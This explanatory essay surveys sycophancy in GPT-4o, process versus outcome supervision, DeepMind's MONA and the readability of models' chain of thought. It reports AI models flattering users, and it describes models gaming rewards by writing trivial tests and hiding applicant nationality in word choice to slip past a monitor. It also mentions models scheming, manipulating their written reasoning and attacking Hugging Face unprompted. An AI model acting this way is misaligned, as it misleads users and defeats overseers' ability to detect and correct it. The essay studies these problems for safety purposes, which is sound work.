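OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

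OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account of the update. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

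OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the mistake. The new version did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model over this kind of problem even if trial users liked it.

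As in Nielsen's example of the Comet airliner, customers could see the problem and the manufacturer suffered for it. The flattery was so blatant that it embarrassed OpenAI within days. A milder version would probably have passed the same user trial and stayed in the product, since each user would have seen only a pleasant answer. Lawsuits are another source of pressure. Yang, Zehr and colleagues note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that people have sued OpenAI after cases of delusion and death that critics link to sycophancy. They also note a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o, which suggests that some customers wanted the behaviour that others were suing over.

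### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight preference for flattery among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains this mathematically. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model before RLHF agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user the other 60%. Raters prefer the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons. The preference formula then scores that answer ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, higher than the correction. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/*w*), where *w* is again the strength of the penalty for drift.

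| Penalty for drift (*w*) | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 84% |

With a weak penalty, the model agrees with users far more often than the raters would have wanted. If raters instead slightly prefer corrections, the same process makes the model correct users more often.

To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer the user thought might be right. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected answers were more sycophantic on those questions and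 less so on the others. Reward models therefore score corrections higher more often than not, but the exceptions are common enough to affect many conversations.

### Where the flattery comes from

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that raters deserve less blame than earlier research gave them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large sets of human comparisons. In a set that Anthropic collected, paid raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 36% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25%, with no difference in the rest. In Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right.

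The choice of raters made a big difference when the user was wrong. For false claims about morality or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company that wants a less sycophantic model can therefore start by changing which raters it asks and how it asks them.

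Yang and colleagues tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at each stage of training. The table averages the results across the models. A higher figure means more sycophancy.

| Test | After pretraining | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
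| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters the user when giving personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase came before preference training, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. (Two of the models then had a further stage of training, with rewards for checkable answers.)

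These results may understate the influence of human preferences. Developers often take example answers from existing models, which may have learned to flatter from their own preference training. Comparing the stages within one model would not detect this. The three models are also much smaller than commercial ones, and none learned from the thumbs-up clicks of millions of users. Even so, the results make it unlikely that a company could solve the problem by fixing the preference stage alone.

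Replacing human raters with AI does not automatically help. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for non-human feedback, which could avoid raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge can introduce the same bias if its instructions stress qualities such as empathy, supportiveness or social harmony. Versions of a small model trained with such judges went along with users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions whose judges were told to play those qualities down. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce it, but few companies would leave empathy out of a chatbot's constitution.

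A direct remedy is to subtract points from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a deduction of 0.41 would keep agreement at 40% no matter how weak the penalty for drift is. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a correction prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. A model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

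Even a well-trained model can become more sycophantic when it is given information about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, the largest effect they measured in a finished product. Earlier conversations also increased it, even when they came from a different person, while long neutral text slightly reduced it. Companies add memory and personal profiles to make chatbots more useful and to keep customers, so they are unlikely to remove these features to reduce flattery.

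## Rewarding sound reasoning steps instead of right answers

RLHF usually rewards a finished answer, and a model can earn that reward with flattery. Process supervision rewards a model for sound reasoning steps, while outcome supervision rewards it only for the final result. If a model solves an equation with two mistakes that cancel out, outcome supervision gives it full marks and process supervision does not. The nonprofit research organisation Ought tried to make process supervision a normal way to build AI through a product, a research assistant called Elicit.

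### Ought's case for supervising steps

People often trust a complicated system before they have seen it work. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan well. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason.

Some tasks take too long to produce a result that AI can learn from. A company learns within minutes whether a video kept someone watching, but a forecast about a vaccine could take thirty years to check. Ought expected that AI that could learn only from results would become good at holding people's attention and much less good at policy or long-term planning.

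Ought also worried that AI systems would game the measures used to judge them. Any result that a company can measure is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable system will raise the measurement in whatever way is easiest. A very capable system might tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions. A system has less opportunity to do this if each of its parts does a job that people understand.

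A developer can almost always raise a system's score by tuning all its parts together towards that score, a method called end-to-end training, but the parts then stop doing separate jobs that anyone can follow. According to *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a summary of Ought's argument, entrenched architectures are hard to move away from, and much more so when they are outcome-based. As with light-water reactors, the approach that got ahead would keep attracting the money and expertise. Ought therefore wanted step-based systems to become competitive early.

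"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (2022) argued that process-based systems were still ahead of outcome-based ones because most software used little machine learning, but acknowledged that end-to-end systems had replaced earlier, more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. It expressed hope that impressive results from process supervision would change researchers' habits.

### How Elicit divided up the work

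In *My notes for managees at Ought*, Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller called Elicit "our bet on the compositional approach", which builds a large task out of small ones that people understand. He thought this approach might be a safer way to train powerful AI if it could scale as well as end-to-end training.

Ought's *Elicit*, its page about the product, explains that the team started with literature reviews because researchers most wanted help with them and because there were already well-developed methods for doing them. Suppose someone wants to know whether to take iron supplements. Ought's example of a process went roughly as follows:

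1. Clarify the question, including the type of supplement and the benefit the person hopes for.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. Ask of each paper whether it studied similar people, whether it was a randomised trial or combined several, and whether it had serious flaws.
4. Discard the papers that fail any of these tests.
5. Summarise the rest, or relax the question and search again if none remain.

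Ought trained a separate model for each kind of step, using human examples or feedback on that step alone. An outcome-based approach would instead train one network to turn questions into answers that users rate highly. A compromise would keep the steps but let the system learn whichever search terms lead to the best-rated answers, which may not be the terms a person would choose.

According to the OECD, Elicit could also search the references of papers a user had selected, and later papers that cited them, much as researchers do by hand. Ought released a programming tool, the Interactive Composition Explorer, that displays each step a program takes with a language model.

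### From nonprofit project to company

In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and transferred most of its staff. Ought (2023) said that an independent board, which included Paul Christiano, had approved the sale so that Elicit could raise money and grow. Ought kept a stake in Elicit, which raised $9m in its first funding round and reported more than 200,000 users a month. In a post that October, Elicit still named process supervision as one of its two main contributions to AI safety.

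Elicit made its visible steps a selling point. When it launched automatic research reports, it told customers that they could understand and edit every intermediate step, and contrasted this with rival tools for more casual questions. By late 2026, Elicit claimed over 5 million researchers as users. It let them search 138 million papers and provided a citation for each sentence it generated.

Elicit's main new product is a research agent that can do more varied work than its original design. Elicit said it introduced the agent because the fixed procedure of a systematic review worked well for many questions but not for others, such as comparing products across regulatory filings. The version launched in August 2026 is for high-stakes decisions, and Elicit describes its software as a "proprietary harness" trained to avoid reasoning mistakes. Since September, the agent has been able to repeat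 a task daily or weekly and report back for review (Annamalai, 2026, *Introducing Routines*).

Users still need to check the results even when they can see the steps. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects independent evaluations, reports that Elicit's results contain a smaller share of irrelevant papers than those of full professional searches, but miss more of the relevant ones. Elicit also makes mistakes when it extracts data, though users can catch these more easily when they can see the source of each claim.

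### OpenAI's test on mathematics

In May 2023, OpenAI published the impressive result that Ought had hoped for. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to recognise good solutions to mathematics problems. The first used only whether each solution's final answer was right. The second used labels from people who marked individual steps as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first bad one.

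OpenAI collected about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more out of each label, it mostly showed people solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. A smaller experiment suggested that selecting solutions this way made the labels 2.6 times as efficient.

The step-based reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates. A ten-step solution in which each step had a 98% probability of being correct would score 0.98^10, or about 82%. If nine steps had a probability of 99% and one had 30%, the score would fall to about 27%, and a reader could see which step had lowered it.

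A version of GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked one. On 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the step-based model's choice was right 78.2% of the time. The result-based model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The researchers also tested the models on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions to each problem.

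| Exam | Problems | Step-based choice | Result-based choice | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC competitions | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The step-based model's overall advantage is large, but on the AMC competitions it is only three or four problems. The two models had also learned from different sets of solutions. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used the large step-based model to label the same data for smaller reward models, and step labels gave better results at every data set size. An earlier study of primary-school arithmetic problems had found little difference in final accuracy, which they attributed to its smaller number of step labels.

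"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax and that this could increase its adoption. It cited Ought for the view that process supervision was also inherently safer. The researchers did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. A limitation that turned out to matter more was that they tested reward models as judges of finished solutions and deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

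### Learning from answers a program can check

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the new reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from final results alone. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's answer with the right one, and for programming problems it ran the model's code on a set of tests. A separate reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in the right places.

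R1-Zero attempted each problem 16 times, and the training method compared each attempt with the group:

**advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes everything in the four successful attempts more likely, including any bad steps that happened to do no harm. Over many problems, good habits lead to right answers more often than bad ones do, so training reinforces them more.

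R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On the same 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had used, it reached 95.9%, and the finished R1 reached 97.3%. Much of the improvement since 2023 probably came from better language models in general, since an ordinary DeepSeek chat model already scored 90.2%. Some of the problems may also have been in the training data. But R1 made only one attempt at each problem, whereas OpenAI's step-based model chose from up to 1,860 solutions.

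DeepSeek had tried step-based rewards early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them. The first was that reasoning in general is hard to divide into clear steps. A line of algebra is an obvious step, but the boundaries are much less clear when a model is planning a program or weighing an argument.

The second was the difficulty of judging whether a step is correct. DeepSeek found that models might not label steps well enough and that human labelling did not scale. OpenAI's project collected 1,085,590 labels before filtering. If each had taken 30 seconds and labellers had earned $20 an hour, the labels would have cost about $180,000. DeepSeek estimated that the computing to train R1 and R1-Zero from its existing base model cost $294,000. A large company could easily afford the labels once, but it would need more for each new subject and as its models began to make different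 mistakes.

DeepSeek's third reason was that a model in training learns to exploit a step-based reward model. It can write reasoning steps that score well but are wrong. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing and complicates training. DeepSeek saw a similar problem with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage.

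Ought expected measures of results to be easy to game and checks on reasoning steps to be safer. In mathematics, the opposite was closer to the truth. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is hard to fool, while a network that scores reasoning only approximates what people want, so it can be gamed too.

Step labels like OpenAI's also work poorly for long reasoning. During training, R1-Zero learned to notice its mistakes and start again, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Multiplying together each step's probability of being correct would lower a solution's score for a mistake even if the model later corrected it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that this self-correction would not have emerged if step rewards had "micromanaged" the reasoning.

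DeepSeek published no scores for its failed attempts and said the failures did not prove the approach unworkable. It still considered step-based reward models good at choosing among finished answers, which is what OpenAI had tested. A separate paper, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), reported that existing step-based reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in the standard collections.

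### MONA and the price of foresight

In the same month, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that keeps Ought's safety argument and accepts a performance cost. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with tricks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless prepares for an undeserved reward later. Their method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it earns only

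**immediate reward + the overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task**

and nothing from what actually happens later.

In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 for passing them. Suppose its program would pass 60% of a demanding set of correct tests but 100% of a trivial set. Under ordinary training, the demanding set earns 1.6 points and the trivial set earns 2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests doesn't depend on whether the program later passes them. Both sets earn 1 point, so the model has no reason to make the tests easy. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less reward than the ordinary one, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

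Another experiment used invented loan applications. A model summarised each one without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its choice of words without the monitor detecting it. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. The MONA model did not do this, and its score levelled off at about the best achievable without using nationality.

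A company that watched only its training scores would have preferred the ordinary model in both experiments. This is a form of the hidden-quality problem in which even the developer can't see what the safer method has gained. MONA can also limit a model, because the overseer won't approve of brilliant ideas that nobody understands yet. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once played a winning move that looked like a blunder to top players, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattery.

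MONA's developers advised against using it to train current systems, because the risks were still limited and companies could catch most of the systems' tricks through monitoring. They wanted the method ready for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

MONA also makes step labels harder to produce cheaply. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) is part of a line of work that tries to replace human labels, often by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. But such labels depend on results, and the more approval depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan experiment on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the smuggling came back. *Extending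 MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces another of their experiments and treats how to construct approval as an open problem.

### Step checking in 2026

Researchers still use process supervision, but many now combine it with checks on results. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step-based reward models as the main reward and uses a verifier to control when their scores count. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step produces the right type of output. Such a check is much harder to game, but it works only where developers can specify the steps in advance.

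*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a solution is right and rewards it only for that prediction. To predict well, the model has to examine the steps, so it becomes better at finding errors without any step labels. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a model to check biological laboratory protocols one step at a time and cites similar work in medicine.

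Leading companies reveal little about how they train their models, so they may use step-based rewards more than their publications suggest. They also have reason to be cautious about these rewards on safety grounds, because grading a model's written reasoning can train it to hide what it is doing.

### Why the early lead did not last

Ought never predicted that step-based systems would win, and it was right that researchers would be drawn to end-to-end training. But its strategy relied on the mistaken hope that good results would be enough to change their habits. OpenAI's study provided those results, but less than two years later DeepSeek found that learning from final answers worked better and used less compute. In mathematics, the safety tax had gone from negative to positive. This fits the adoption rule, which predicts that a design chosen for its performance will be replaced when another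 performs better.

Elicit was too small to prevent this. Its first funding round was tiny by the standards of AI companies, and it had far fewer users than ChatGPT. But a larger Elicit might not have done much better, because its customers were not paying for step-based training of the most powerful models. Times Higher Education reports that Elicit uses versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Its growth therefore brings revenue to companies that decide for themselves how to train those models.

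Process supervision's commercial advantage probably lies mainly in tasks whose results are hard to check. OpenAI tested it on mathematics, where automatic checking made the comparison easy to score but later made step labels unnecessary. Ought's argument had always been strongest for questions without an answer key, such as long-term policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise notes that rewarding results alone may not be enough for subjective tasks.

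Those tasks remain difficult for process supervision too, because DeepSeek's first two objections apply to them even more strongly. Process supervision is most likely to work where a profession has already agreed on the steps, as in systematic reviews and laboratory protocols, and where customers need to check the work. Elicit has customers like these, which gives it a good reason to keep its steps visible, but they have little influence on how other companies train the models it uses.

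## Reasoning that people can read

The reasoning models that OpenAI and DeepSeek trained on final answers still write out their work before they answer, mostly in ordinary language. Companies wanted this text, the chain of thought, because it improves the answers. It also lets an overseer look for signs of misbehaviour, and researchers call how well this works monitorability. Companies got this safety benefit at no extra cost. But newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. Some of these designs are cheaper, so keeping the reasoning readable may now cost money.

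### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, a standard transformer sends the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which do an enormous number of calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. This makes it hard to solve problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before, much as a person struggles to multiply two six-digit numbers in their head.

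A model can get round the limit by writing, since its upper layers can send information back to the lower ones only through the text. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it reads that result at the start of its next pass and can build on it. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

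In 2022 Google researchers showed a large language model a few solved examples before asking it primary-school arithmetic problems. It solved about 18% when the examples gave only answers and about 57% when they included the steps. Developers later trained models to write much longer chains of thought, and Hashim credits this technique with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the past two years.

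### A safety benefit that came free

Companies have already caught misbehaviour by reading models' chains of thought. The behaviours found include cheating on tasks and scheming, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only a model's actions and answers.

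Readable reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*).

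The reasoning is informative partly because companies gave up process supervision. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that if training grades only the outcome and not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text. DeepSeek dropped step-based rewards because they were hard to get right, but this also removed a reason for its models to write misleading steps.

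A chain of thought is an incomplete record of what happens inside a model. The Frontier Model Forum's brief says that monitoring the chain of thought works best against harms that need complex reasoning, because the model has to write much of that reasoning down. Monitoring will miss harms that need little reasoning.

Customers rarely see the full text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI has hidden most of it since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the text from pressure to make it presentable, and a secondary one was to stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the output. The Forum likewise declines to recommend publishing chains of thought, so that developers feel no need to tidy them up. Hiding the reasoning may well keep it more honest, but it also means customers can't tell whether one company's model reasons more legibly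 than another's, so they have no reason to pay more for legibility.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures opaque serial depth, the longest run of step-by-step computation a model can do without producing something a person can read. Each calculation can combine at most two numbers, and calculations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two totals.

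Their simplest example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights (1 step) and applies a simple function to each result (1 step), which makes 2.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four products (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which makes 3.

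The depth is 2 + 4 + 3, or 9. A looped version could send the results of the second hidden layer back through the same layer before going on to the output. Each extra pass adds 4 steps, so two passes give a depth of 13 and ten passes give 45. The looped network has the same weights as the original and still produces one number, but with ten passes it can take five times as many steps before anyone sees a result.

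Real models are much deeper. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits of 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps in the largest model.

Architecture can matter far more than model size. The figures below are invented and are based on 4,000 steps per pass through the layers.

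| Design | Longest unreadable computation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass | 4,000 |
| Looped transformer, all layers used twice | Two passes | 8,000 |
| Recurrent network that carries hidden numbers from each token to the next, at 12 steps a token | One pass, plus 10,000 tokens of text | 124,000 |
| Latent chain of thought, 1,000 thoughts long | 1,000 passes | 4,000,000 |
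| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | Any number of passes | No limit |

In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal numbers back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A looped transformer is a much milder change, because it still writes a token after a fixed number of passes.

Some efficient designs may reduce the depth. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, which makes it cheaper to run than a conventional model with as many parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator computed a depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers, so not all of the difference comes from the experts. Companies adopted this design to save money, and it doesn't seem to have made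 models' reasoning harder to read.

The measure gives only the most a model could do in one stretch, and a model may do much less. There is also no precise test for what counts as readable, so someone has to decide. A model could in principle hide meaning in ordinary words, which would make the text useless to an overseer without changing the measured depth.

### What a company gains from latent reasoning

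A token carries much less information than the internal state that produced it. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 152,000 carries at most log₂(152,000), or roughly 17 bits. The internal state might consist of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, which is 32,768 bits, or about 1,900 times as much. No network uses all of that capacity, but a model that passes these numbers directly to its next step can keep several half-formed ideas that would be lost in choosing a single word. It may also need fewer tokens to reach an answer, which would save computing time.

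Looped transformers are the version closest to commercial use. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026. It sends each token through its 22 blocks of layers twice. This saves memory because the company stores the weights of only 22 blocks, but each token takes about as much computation as it would in a 44-block model. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

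Geiping and colleagues used many more loops in a 2025 experiment that Raschka describes. Their model had 3.5 billion parameters, with two blocks at the start, four in the middle that it could repeat, and two at the end. With 32 loops, each token went through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2, or 132 blocks. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever ran the model could later choose 8, 32 or 64. Extra loops stopped helping on a test of common sense after about eight, but arithmetic and programming continued to improve with more.

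Looping can use a lot of computation. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's Ouro sends each token through 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192 block passes. ByteDance reported that its small looped models could match conventional ones of up to 12 billion parameters. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so most of the advantage was in memory. Ouro was also trained to predict when a token had been through enough loops, but Raschka notes that the publicly released software runs all four anyway, so it saves no computation on easy tokens.

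Extra loops seem to help with reasoning but not with knowledge. In other experiments Raschka reports, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise, but improved its results on multi-step maths problems, for which models otherwise rely on a chain of thought.

A fair estimate of the savings from looping has to hold other resources equal. SMELT, a September 2026 study, compared looped and conventional models that used about the same computation per token, the same number of parameters and the same working memory. By its estimate, the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same quality. A company that avoided looping would therefore need about 7% to 22% more computation than a rival that used it, or an extra $73m to $220m to match a $1bn training run. If looping makes a model harder to oversee, that extra spending is the safety tax on avoiding it. Kahn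 gives a much larger saving of 50% to 90% but doesn't name the studies behind it.

### Whether it will replace written reasoning

A company would not normally rebuild its products for a 7% saving, but looping doesn't require it to. A looped transformer still processes all the words of a training text together, so it runs well on existing chips. In a full latent chain of thought, each thought can be computed only after the one before it, so developers who trained one on trillions of words would lose much of the speed that made transformers successful.

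That obstacle may shrink. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that recurrent designs become more practical as companies spend more of their computing on reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce its answers one token at a time in that kind of training anyway. Kahn adds that recurrent designs are also attractive because rivals can train a model on someone else's written reasoning, and reasoning that never appears as text is harder to copy.

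The results so far give some reasons for doubt. Nanbeige's training became less stable with more loops. In an August 2026 study that Raschka discusses, a model that passed its internal state from one token to the next wrote shorter reasoning on a maths test without losing accuracy. But its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. Written reasoning also helps engineers find out why a product fails, and it lets a model draw on the vast amount of human explanation in its training data.

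Companies therefore seem more likely to add small amounts of latent reasoning to models that still reason in text than to drop the chain of thought altogether. That could still weaken oversight a good deal. In a conventional model, the developer fixes the number of layers before training and can't easily add more. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* warns that a company might train a looped model with few loops and increase the number later with little or no extra training, as Geiping and colleagues did.

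### OpenAI's Astra

This became a public argument on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in Astra, the model it was about to release. According to Hashim, the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The Information also reported that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

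Many safety researchers were alarmed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Others worried less about Astra than about the example it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

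Pachocki replied on social media within hours. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He added that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and that the method was becoming less reliable for reasons other than changes in architecture.

Pachocki's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Astra is looped. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but points out that a model could also reach twice GPT-4's depth by having twice as many ordinary layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the same post. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping, which goes further than Pachocki's quoted words. Pachocki's essay of 6 September does not mention looping. Three months later, *Hillclimbing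 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still called Astra only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from a full latent chain of thought. A model that loops 32 layers twice is no deeper than one with 64 ordinary layers, which nobody would have objected to. Fabien Roger, a researcher, had earlier proposed that a model should count as reasoning mainly in text if it never does more than 100,000 steps in a row without writing. By his count, GPT-3 did about 400 steps per token, so it could have run through its layers 250 times per token without exceeding that limit.

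Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks such a limit is far too generous. The experts he consulted on the theory of computation told him that a cap on depth is useful only if it is very low. Some experimental evidence supports this. One study measured the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can do without writing anything down, and estimated that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double that length. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers could handle tasks about six times as long. The estimate is rough, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, but doubling the depth may still matter more than it seems.

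Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could easily increase Astra's depth later, and whether the design would lead naturally to much deeper successors. Pachocki's statement covers only the models as OpenAI runs them now.

Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka reports that OpenAI acknowledged this in its safety documentation and mostly linked it to shorter, less informative reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, adds that the model has become much better at working without a chain of thought and at controlling what it writes there. None of this shows that looping is the cause. Raschka observes that larger and better models have always needed fewer written steps, because they make fewer mistakes to correct.

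Pachocki's essay lists three causes, and looping is not one of them. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and companies do have to supervise those messages. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November but added that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning too. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

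This is a more serious commercial problem than looping. A company that avoids looping pays somewhat more for training, but one that doesn't improve its pretraining gives up much of what makes a new model worth buying.

### Diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a block of meaningless tokens and improves them together over several rounds until they form an answer. This can be much faster because the model settles many words in each round. But if it passes unreadable numbers from one round to the next, it can do a lot of reasoning before any text appears.

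Researchers tested whether that had happened in DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google's Gemma family. They first calculated its opaque serial depth as 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes in the usual order. They then restricted the information passed between rounds to readable tokens. The model performed as well as before, so it had not depended on information the tokens left out. When they counted those tokens as readable, the depth fell to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

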